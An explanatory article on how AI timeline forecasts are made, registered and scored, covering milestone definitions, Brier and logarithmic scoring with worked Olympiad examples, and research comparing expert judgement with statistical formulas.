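# Forecasting AI timelines by intuition and by explicit models

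## What an AI timeline forecast is and two ways to make one

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person, though forecasters also set dates for narrower achievements such as automating programming. Officials use these forecasts to plan policy, investors to allocate capital, and laboratories to set research agendas. Forecasters can make a judgement forecast by stating numbers directly from intuition, or build an explicit model by writing equations, estimating the quantities in them and computing a date.

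Either way, a usable forecast needs a milestone, a date and a probability. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten once argued over a forecast with all three: a 25% chance, by 2027, of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The last of the nine predictions in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* reads only "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean post whose title asks whether that prediction will be scorable, points out that Benaich didn't define AGI. The report also gives no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether the prediction is a hunch or a near-certainty. The expert panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) worked from a definition, roughly AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional across non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's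 median answer, as Lee reports it, was 2050.

Some forecasts are also conditional. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If governments imposed a long pause next spring and no such system arrived in 2027, we would learn little about how good the forecast was.

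### Median, most likely year and range

A single date with a single probability captures only a small part of what a forecaster believes. A full forecast gives a probability for every date. Surveys approximate this by asking each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then fit a continuous distribution to each person's answers and combine the results. This produces a cumulative curve, which shows the chance that the milestone has arrived by each year.

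Here is an invented forecast of that kind for some milestone.

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
| 2029 | 12% | 38% |
| 2030 | 8% | 46% |
| 2031 | 6% | 52% |
| 2032–2035 | 14% | 66% |
| 2036–2040 | 12% | 78% |
| 2041–2050 | 12% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | 100% |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2028, though in this forecast there is still a 74% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of that year. The median, the date by which the milestone has an even chance of having arrived, falls in 2031. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2050.

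The median is later than the mode because the distribution is lopsided. The milestone cannot arrive in the past, but it could arrive decades after the most likely year. Forecasters seldom report an average date because the "never" in the bottom row cannot be averaged with years.

The difference between a forecast's median and its mode, the single most likely year, caused confusion over *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. Its co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's timing matched the median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the writing began. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved later, and 2027 was close to the team's mode, but many readers took it for the date the team expected. According to the AI Futures Project's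 *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* later compared this old mode with the date a newer model gave when every input was set to its median, and reported the difference as a delay. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 (as of April 2025) to December 2030 (as of January 2026), but by less than the headlines implied.

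### What has to arrive

The choice of milestone can change a forecast date more than any disagreement about the technology. These milestones come up most often in the forecasts discussed here.

| Milestone | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
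| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines outperform people at every task |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation is fully automatable |
| Transformative AI | AI changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116, although the two milestones sound almost alike. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

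*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses those 69 years as its main example of how definitions drive disagreement. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked it. The review separates three events that forecasters conflate: an AI with the ability exists somewhere, businesses use it, and the effects appear in productivity or employment. After electricity reached American factories, the sector's productivity gains took another two to four decades to appear. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The argument on Astral Codex Ten also conflated ability with economic effects. The forecast concerned what AI would be able to do, and a reader responded by proposing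 a bet on whether employment in knowledge work would fall 5% by the end of 2027. Someone could consistently believe the forecast and refuse the bet.

RAND's distinction between ability and economic deployment is useful, but it does not explain the survey result very well. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation of labour requires both, whereas the survey's milestone is that all occupations become *automatable*, which depends only on what machines could do. If machines beat people at every task, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the wording, with people answering differently when they picture whole jobs instead of tasks. The gap also appeared in the 2022 survey, which put the two milestones at 2060 and 2164.

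Forecasts that use the same term may be predicting different things. In older surveys, HLMI meant machines that could carry out most human professions about as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than outperforming everyone at everything. The RAND review quotes both definitions.

### The two recipes

*Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, by the blogger dynomight, describes the two methods. The classic method is to think hard and then make up some numbers. The mathematical method is to think hard, make up a formal model, make up some numbers, and plug them into the model.

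The first method can still produce a full distribution. dynomight started with a chart of AI systems' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI completes at a given success rate (here 80%), measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He drew 50 curves on the chart by hand, each a future he found plausible, and counted how many had reached a given task length by each year. For one-month tasks, the median was 2032, with a 10th-to-90th percentile range of 2028 to 2039. For ten-year tasks, he gives a median of 2037, but only 54% of his curves reach that length by 2050, so his percentiles apparently leave out the curves that never reach it. Counting all 50 curves puts the median between 2045 and 2050.

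An explicit model of the same chart could be very small. Suppose the time horizon keeps doubling at a fixed pace. Then

*months to wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)*

In an invented example, the present horizon is 5 hours, the required horizon is 2,000 hours (about a working year) and the doubling time is 4 months. The horizon has to grow 400-fold, which takes 8.6 doublings, or just under three years. With a doubling time of 7 months, it would take about five years. Since nobody knows the inputs exactly, modellers usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which they give each input a range, draw values at random thousands of times and compute a date from each draw. The resulting collection of dates is the forecast.

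The main families of published forecast divide along the same line. Surveys and crowd platforms collect judgements, while models of computing power and extrapolated trends calculate. Sarma and colleagues find something to like and something to distrust in each:

- Surveys reach people who know the research at first hand, but those people have no track record on AGI, and their answers shift with the phrasing.
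- Crowd platforms react quickly to news and do well on short-term questions. They need a target precise enough to settle, which tends to mean an easier target and an earlier date. On Metaculus, the best known, the median for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.
- Models of computing power start from measurable things such as chips and dollars and bring their assumptions into the open, yet a modest change in one biological estimate can move the answer by decades.
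- Extrapolated trends stay closest to the data and cannot foresee a break in it.

Hardly anyone uses only one of these methods. Forecasters who build explicit models still use judgement to choose the inputs. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one year, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. In the equation above, with a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

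Forecasters use judgement again after running a model, to adjust its result for whatever it leaves out. The AI Futures Project calls the adjusted result an all-things-considered forecast. In April 2025, two versions of the group's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, partly because he thought the model might rest on confused reasoning. In January 2026, he placed the Automated Coder a year and a half later than the newer model did. He placed TED-AI a year and a half earlier, because the model left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy.

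Models also influence judgement. The research organisation Epoch AI once sorted ten prominent forecasts into model-based and judgement-based lists. The researcher Ajeya Cotra appears on both, with a median of 2052 from her model and 2040 from a later personal update that still drew on it. Epoch AI's staff also weighted the forecasts by how much they trusted each one, which gave a median of 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgements. They averaged the two groups by different formulas, so the exact size of the gap means little. But they took the earlier date for the judgements seriously, since people who state their own timelines seem to be using information that none of the models contained.

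### The outside view

With either method, a forecaster has to decide how much to consider the details of the present case. A forecaster who takes the outside view sets those details aside and predicts from similar cases or past trends. In dynomight's example, the number of countries with nuclear weapons has risen by nine in 80 years, so a first guess for 2105 is about 18. The forecaster would then adjust for particulars, such as what other governments have learned from North Korea. The inside view starts from the particulars, which for AI are the growth of computing power, the improvement of algorithms and the money available.

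The nuclear example is a judgement forecast, but an outside-view forecast can also come from an explicit model. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model, which Epoch AI's staff rated the best of its type, treats AI research as a run of attempts that have all failed so far. It generalises Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance that the next attempt succeeds after *n* failures and no successes is 1/(*n* + 2). Counting one attempt a year from 1956, when the field got its name, through 2019 gives 64 failures, so the chance of success in 2020 would be 1 in 66, or about 1.5%. Davidson did not use the rule unmodified, because it implies that the founders of the field had a 50% chance of success in their first year. His version gave transformative AI an 11% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

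Choosing what to count is difficult. If the count starts in 2012, when deep learning took off, the same formula gives 1 in 10. In Epoch AI's comparison, all three outside-view models had medians beyond 2100, while the two inside-view models had medians of 2052 and 2064.

### Grounds for confidence about the near future

Forecasters who give high probabilities for the next few years appeal to a handful of grounds, often several at once.

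- A measured trend has held steady: Kokotajlo and colleagues called the time-horizon measurements of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding.
- The forecaster has hands-on experience with the newest systems and finds them more capable than expected, as Kokotajlo did with Claude Opus 4.6.
- Someone has inside knowledge of a laboratory: the biggest single influence on the November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues was METR's estimate that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is making progress about twice as fast as it used to.
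- The forecaster has a good past record, which is why Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recommends Kokotajlo to its readers as the author of a 2021 forecast that later read like a garbled but reasonable history of the next four years.
- Different methods agree, and Sarma and colleagues count it as a stronger signal that surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates.

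## How a public prediction is registered and scored

A forecaster's record is useful only if other people can check it. The forecaster therefore has to publish each prediction with a date, so that nobody can quietly change it later. Each prediction needs a probability and resolution criteria, which are the rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether it came true. Someone also has to name a judge beforehand to apply those rules.

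Most disputes concern a question's resolution criteria. Metaculus compares these to a legal contract, because two forecasters who read them differently are in effect answering different questions, and one will get a bad score through no fault of their own. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from cultured animal products for under $100. By late 2021 it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling regularly, and an arbiter had to settle the bet.

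In a similar case in July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that their experimental language models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. That was just enough for a gold medal. Forecasters had been predicting this for years in several places under slightly different rules, so the same event produced different answers.

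- In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of its 2022 tournament, the July results counted as gold.
- Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money market with a deadline at the end of 2025, resolved Yes. Its judges were the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and either could settle it by acknowledging that an AI had succeeded.
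- Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal on it?* (2025) resolved No, because the public had no access to the winning models before the contest.
- Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) stayed open, because neither model was open-source.
- *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a market with about $1 million of trading, promised a Yes if "any AI" won gold but named two prize contests as its source. In the last trades listed, a Yes share cost a tenth of a cent.

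Anyone who compared only the headlines would think that these crowds disagreed about AI. Much of the difference was in the small print.

### Places to register a prediction

| Place | What it records | What it tends to omit |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post | A name, a date and the reasoning | Criteria, a judge and often a probability |
| Metaculus question | Criteria, each forecaster's dated probabilities and a combined forecast | The reasoning |
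| Prediction market | A price at every moment | What each trader believes, and why |
| Bet | Two names, a stake and who took which side | Each side's exact probability |
| Expert panel | Many people's probabilities on identical questions at one time | The name beside each number, and later changes of mind |

A bet at even odds shows only that one person's probability is above 50% and the other's is below. Market prices on distant questions can stay wrong if enough traders are reluctant to tie up their money for years. One trader who pushed the Olympiad market down from 58% to 40% thought the bet was a bargain but complained about having money tied up for that long.

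A forecaster can combine these forms. In February 2022, Christiano registered a bet in the blog post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and included most of the details that either form usually lacks. He gave an 8% probability that an AI would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and took Yudkowsky's probability to be 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to its time limits, and a silver medal would earn Yudkowsky no credit. Christiano also wrote that losing would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

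### Turning "AGI 2027" into a question

Nathan Benaich's "AGI 2027" is a good candidate for rewriting. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. "AGI 2027" fails because even a clairvoyant who saw all of 2027 would need to know what Benaich meant by AGI. The version below is one way to rewrite the prediction, with an invented probability.

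| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Will an AI system complete at least 90 of 100 remote freelance jobs in a trial that ends before 1 January 2028 (UTC)? |
| Jobs | A random draw from all remote jobs that a named marketplace lists in September 2027 |
| Success | The client accepts the work without knowing who or what did it, and running the AI costs at most five times the usual human fee |
| Limits | No human helps after the job begins. Unreleased systems count |
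| Source | A report that a named testing organisation publishes before 1 March 2028 |
| Fallback | If the marketplace closes, a named substitute replaces it. If nobody runs the trial, the question lapses without a score |
| Judge | A named panel of three |
| Forecast | 15%, published on 5 December 2026 |

The hardest part to write was the fallback, the rule for resolving the question if nobody ran the trial. If the question resolved No in that case, the 15% would partly be a guess about whether someone would pay for a trial. Metaculus leaves a question unscored by annulling it when the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them, or by labeling it ambiguous when nobody can establish the facts.

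The new question is much narrower than the old one, since an AI could pass the trial and still be very bad at original research. For claims this broad, the Metaculus guidelines suggest several specific questions instead of one. Their example replaces a question about the decline of the United States with questions about its GDP rank, the dollar's share of reserves and the national debt. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* points out that many people would not bother to write questions if every site required as much precision as Metaculus does. Even on Metaculus, a technicality sometimes produces a resolution that differs from the plain answer.

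### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let *p* be the stated probability and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then

*Brier score = (p − o)²*

*logarithmic penalty = −log₂(probability given to what actually happened)*

Lower is better for both scores. A forecaster who says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a penalty of 1 bit, whether or not the event happens. Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives scores twice as large as those used here.

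Brier worried about forecasters "playing the system", or stating something other than what they believed to get a better score. Simpler scores encourage this. Suppose the score is just the probability given to what happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of rolling a six with a fair die. An honest forecaster says 17% and averages 0.72, while one who exaggerates and says 5% averages a higher score, 0.80.

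Under the Brier score it does not. If a forecaster believes that the event has probability *q* but states *p*, the score they should expect is

*q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)*

The last term depends only on how uncertain the event is, so the forecaster can't change it. The term before it is the expected penalty added by misreporting, and it is zero only when *p = q*. For the logarithmic penalty, the expected value is −*q* log₂ *p* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *p*). Setting its slope to zero gives *q/p* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which again holds only at *p = q*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when only the honest forecast gives the best expected score.

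The two scores differ most in how heavily they penalize very confident mistakes. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who says 99.9% does barely worse, at 0.998. Their logarithmic penalties are 6.6 and 10 bits. Someone who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinite logarithmic penalty, which is why Metaculus doesn't accept forecasts above 99.9% or below 0.1%.

### Scoring the Olympiad forecasts

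In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people who were highly accurate in past tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold level by 2025, while domain experts gave it 8.6%. The table also includes Christiano and Yudkowsky, who forecast on slightly different terms.

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score | Log penalty | Log penalty had it not happened |
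|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 5.4 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 3.5 bits | 0.13 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 3.6 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 2.6 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.250 | 1.0 bit | 1.0 bit |

The two tournament groups have almost equally bad Brier scores, but their logarithmic penalties differ by 1.9 bits, which means the experts gave the event 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who initially trusted the two groups equally, and had no other evidence, should now trust the experts 3.7 times as much.

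Before the contest, Christiano worked out that Yudkowsky would gain 1 bit if there was a gold medal, and that he himself would gain only about an eighth of a bit if there wasn't. He first wrote that a gold medal should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own. A reader objected that an increase of about 5% would be more reasonable, given how little time either man had spent on the question, and Christiano moved the doubling to a footnote.

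Luck also affected the result. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far harder than anything an AI had solved. If one more of the problems had been hard, AI might not have won gold that year, and the 2.3% forecast would have received an excellent score.

### Calibration

A single outcome can't show whether 8% was the right probability, because an event with an 8% chance still happens about one time in twelve. Over many forecasts, a reader can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Brier grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained only half the time when the forecaster had said 80% or more, and 7% of the time when the forecaster had said less than 20%. The forecasts separated wet periods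 from dry ones, but the high probabilities should have been lower.

A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery want forecasts to be as sharp as possible, meaning concentrated on few outcomes, while staying calibrated. The Brier and logarithmic scores reflect both calibration and sharpness.

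### Scoring a date before the event

Forecasts of AGI usually spread probability over decades, but part of each forecast can be scored every year, before AGI arrives. Suppose Ana gives some milestone a 26% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and Ben gives it 5%. If it has not arrived by then, Ana's Brier score for that forecast is 0.068 and her logarithmic penalty is 0.43 bits, while Ben's are 0.0025 and 0.07 bits.

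Ben is slightly ahead but could still lose. If the milestone arrives in 2031, to which Ana gave 6% and Ben 2%, their penalties for the whole forecast are 4.1 and 5.6 bits, and Ana wins. The final penalty includes the interim one. Ana originally put 74% of her probability after 2028, and the 6% she gave 2031 is 8.1% of that. The penalty for 8.1% is 3.6 bits, which added to her interim penalty of 0.43 bits gives 4.1 after rounding.

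A forecaster who predicts a late date always looks good until the event happens. Someone who says "never" has a perfect score until that day and an infinite penalty afterwards. A forecast whose median date passes without the event loses 1 bit, because the forecaster had put 50% on the dates up to then, but it hasn't failed. There is almost nothing to score yet in the forecast by Lifland and colleagues of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

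A question about whether something will happen before a deadline can resolve Yes early but can't resolve No until the deadline passes. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. A reviewer who looked in 2028 only at resolved questions with a 2030 deadline would find that they had all resolved Yes. In AI, this makes progress look faster, and bold forecasters look better, than they were. Scoring every forecast as of a chosen date, including forecasts of events that haven't happened, avoids this bias.

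### How many questions a record needs

Suppose that events of some kind happen 80% of the time. One forecaster says 80% every time and another says 60%. Over many events, their average Brier scores will be about 0.16 and 0.20, respectively.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Says 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Lead of the better forecaster | 0.12 | −0.28 | 0.04 |

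The better forecaster leads by an average of 0.04 per question, but the lead on any one question is either 0.12, with probability 0.8, or −0.28, with probability 0.2. Those two values are 0.40 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.40 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16, four times the average lead. Averaging over *n* independent questions reduces the standard error to 0.16/√*n*. With 64 questions, the standard error is 0.02 and the expected lead is twice that. The worse forecaster would still come out ahead about one time in fifty.

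More generally, when the true frequency is *q* and the worse forecaster says *p*, the number needed is

*n = 16q(1 − q) ÷ (p − q)²*

If the worse forecaster says 70% and not 60%, the answer is 256. Few people have published that many scorable predictions about AI.

Independence is an even bigger problem. AI questions tend to succeed or fail together, because one general advance in language models can raise the scores on a dozen benchmarks. In the 2022 tournament AI beat expectations on all four of the benchmark questions that the Forecasting Research Institute highlighted. If *ρ* is the correlation between the score differences on any two questions, then *n* questions carry the information of only

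*n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

independent ones. With 64 questions and a correlation of 0.2, that is 64/13.6, or about five. The worse forecaster now finishes ahead roughly one time in four. Writing more questions of the same kind barely helps, since at this correlation the formula never rises above five, even for a thousand questions. What helps is a record that covers several separate periods, or several subjects that do not move together.

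### Ways a record can mislead

All of this assumes a complete record. A forecaster who makes ten private guesses, each with a 50% chance, and later publicises only the five that came true will appear to have been right every time. Proper scoring doesn't prevent this, because it rewards honest probabilities only on the questions a forecaster answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports a complaint about an older Metaculus rule, under which forecasters could gain points on many questions even if they were maximally wrong. The rule was proper, but it gave anyone who wanted points a reason to answer all of those questions, even without knowing anything about them.

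Forecasters can also make their record look better by choosing easy questions. Anyone can get a Brier score close to zero by predicting that the sun will rise, so Gneiting and Raftery regard scores as directly comparable only when the forecasters have answered exactly the same questions. Metaculus now ranks tournament entrants by a "peer score", the average gap between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question. A lone blogger can come closest to this by committing in advance to a list of questions and finding someone else who will answer them too.

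Forecasters who grade their own predictions can be generous to themselves, particularly where the wording was loose. The Olympiad bet avoided this problem because the market resolved only after Christiano, who stood to lose, confirmed the result. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, some readers had thought the result settled the bet and others that it did not count yet. A loser's concession is much better evidence than a winner's claim of victory. Predictions without an opponent therefore need an outside judge, as do the scorecards that some forecasters publish.

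Some questions become obsolete. A benchmark's maintainers may stop updating it, or a prize may close. Unless a question's wording forbids it, Metaculus replaces a source that no longer works with the nearest working equivalent. The question can then still be resolved, but this gives some discretion back to the judge. A question can also remain answerable but stop mattering. In 2022, Christiano expected an AI winning Olympiad gold to be significant evidence that powerful AI was nearer. By the time one did, Epoch AI thought it showed little that earlier results had not.

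### From one-year questions to ten-year questions

Most scored predictions about AI cover a year or two, but the forecasts people care about often cover ten or more. There is little evidence on whether skill at the shorter forecasts carries over to the longer ones. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined 69 resolved questions and found no strong sign that accuracy was worse at about two years than at under one. This is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence about accuracy at ten years.

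The Forecasting Research Institute compared its participants' accuracy on 38 short-run questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so accurate forecasters were about as likely to hold one view of the long-run risks as the other. A reader therefore cannot settle the long-run disagreement by siding with whoever did better in the short run. This does not show that good short-run forecasters are bad at long-run questions, since nobody knows the answers to those yet.

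The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the participants answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

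## Experiments on human judgement and statistical formulas in other fields

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 studies in which professionals and formulas had predicted the same outcomes. The professionals weighed each case in their heads, while the formulas combined recorded facts by a fixed rule. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well as the professionals in every study, after allowing for a statistical error in one of them.

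In the oldest of these studies, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess examined 3,000 men on parole from three Illinois prisons and counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and type of offence, were favourable for each man. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that only one of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Accounts differ on how well the prison psychiatrists predicted. Grove and Meehl report that they were slightly better than the count at predicting success and far worse at predicting failure, while in Recht's figures the count did at least as well on both. The count also covered every man, whereas the psychiatrists were undecided about many.

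Wittman's (1941) study of electroshock therapy is closer to AI forecasting, because its formula used subjective inputs. Her scale had 30 items, some as impressionistic as whether a patient had an "oral-erotic" character, and she chose the weights by judgement after reading earlier research. The scale predicted the right outcome for about 81% of 343 patients, and the psychiatrists for about 45%. So a formula can do well even when many of its inputs and weights are guesses. But Wittman knew from earlier studies which kinds of patient tended to recover, whereas AI forecasters have no earlier arrivals of AGI to study.

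Later research mostly supported Meehl. Grove, Zald and colleagues collected 136 studies and counted a method as better only if its advantage was at least roughly equivalent to 60% accuracy versus 50%. In Grove and Meehl's summary, the formula was better in 64 studies, the professionals were better in 8, and the two roughly tied in 64. The full version, published in 2000, counts one of the formula's wins as a tie. The professionals had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and they never had less. Their experience and training made little difference.

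The collection covers predictions about health and human behaviour, from throat infections to bankruptcies, but includes no forecasts of technology. Its studies also compared predictions with the outcomes of many similar cases, which nobody can do for the arrival of AGI.

### Formulas with equal or random weights

Many of these formulas used weights that a statistician had fitted to past outcomes. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) examined how much the fitting mattered. Dawes and a colleague built 10,000 formulas for each of five datasets. People chose the variables and whether each counted for or against the outcome, but the size of every weight was random. The two researchers also tried weighting all the variables equally, after putting them on a common scale. The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means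 no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| Prediction | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
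| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights matched or beat the average judge every time. Equal weights always beat both, and they beat fitted weights in three of the four available comparisons. Fitting is worthwhile only with plenty of data, which Dawes takes to mean 15 or 20 cases per variable.

The exact weights matter little because different weightings of the same variables tend to give similar rankings. Suppose *X* and *Y* are unrelated and on the same scale. One formula is *X* + 2*Y* and the other is 2*X* + *Y*, so they disagree completely about which variable deserves double weight. Their results still have a correlation of

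*(1 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (1² + 2²) = 0.8*

Dawes's simplest formula subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they make love. In one study, as retold by Harford (2026) in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, the result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples and negative for all 12 unhappy couples.

People were still essential to these results. Dawes and his colleague concluded that the trick was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". In another study, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the separate features they had recorded did predict survival.

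These experiments don't show that a rough model of AI progress is good enough as long as its author picks sensible variables. Their results are correlations, which only measure whether a formula puts cases in the right order. Dawes defends this measure because most of these decisions involve choosing the best from a list, such as the best applicants. Doubling every weight in a formula leaves that order unchanged. A timeline model, however, has to produce a date, and the wait predicted by the time-horizon equation doubles if the doubling time does.

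### Why consistency helps

In a study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians diagnosed the 861 patients in the table from their personality tests. Goldberg then fitted a formula to each clinician's answers, without using the true diagnoses. The formulas were more accurate than 26 of the 29 clinicians they imitated. They contained no extra knowledge, but they always produced the same answer from the same test results, while people often give different answers.

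The Brier score shows the cost of inconsistency. Imagine 100 parolees with identical records, 70 of whom will stay out of trouble. A forecaster who says 70% every time gets an average Brier score of 0.21. One who says 50% for half of the men and 90% for the rest, at random, also averages 70% but scores 0.25, which is no better than saying 50% for everyone. In general, if *q* is the true frequency and the variation is random,

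*expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (average forecast − q)² + variance of the forecasts*

A fixed formula reduces the last term to zero, even if it contains no special expertise. In Dawes's data, formulas with random weights did about as well overall as formulas that imitated the judges.

AI forecasters presumably have this problem too. Someone may name an earlier date for AGI in the week after an impressive release than in a quiet month. Putting the forecast into an equation removes this noise only if the modeller leaves the inputs alone. Kokotajlo changed an input after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The change may well have been right, but the consistency of formulas isn't an argument for it.

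Recht offers a more general explanation. If predictions are scored by their average performance, the best possible prediction for people with identical records is how often the outcome happens among them. Finding that frequency is a statistical task, so Recht thinks formulas win almost by definition. This goes a little too far, because professionals in most of the studies had information that the formula lacked and could have won by using it well. But the argument does show that a formula needs a group of similar cases and a future that resembles the past. Recht adds that neither method works if new cases are completely unlike the old ones.

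### Political experts and simple extrapolation

The closest parallel to AI forecasting is probably Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic experts, which ran for almost 20 years. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a typical participant had a doctorate and 12 years of experience, and assigned probabilities to three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports about 28,000 predictions in total.

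The average expert did only slightly better than someone giving each outcome a one-in-three chance, and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. More elaborate statistical models explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best people struggled to exceed 20%, according to a passage from Tetlock's book in *book review expert political judgment* (2019). Experts were also overconfident. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and that more than a quarter of the events they called sure things did not.

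The Berkeley undergraduates in the study did far worse than the experts, so the study does not show that experts are useless, as readers often assume. Experts who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock called foxes, were more accurate than those who applied one big idea everywhere, whom he called hedgehogs. When a result surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs 59% as far as the laws of probability required, and hedgehogs 19%.

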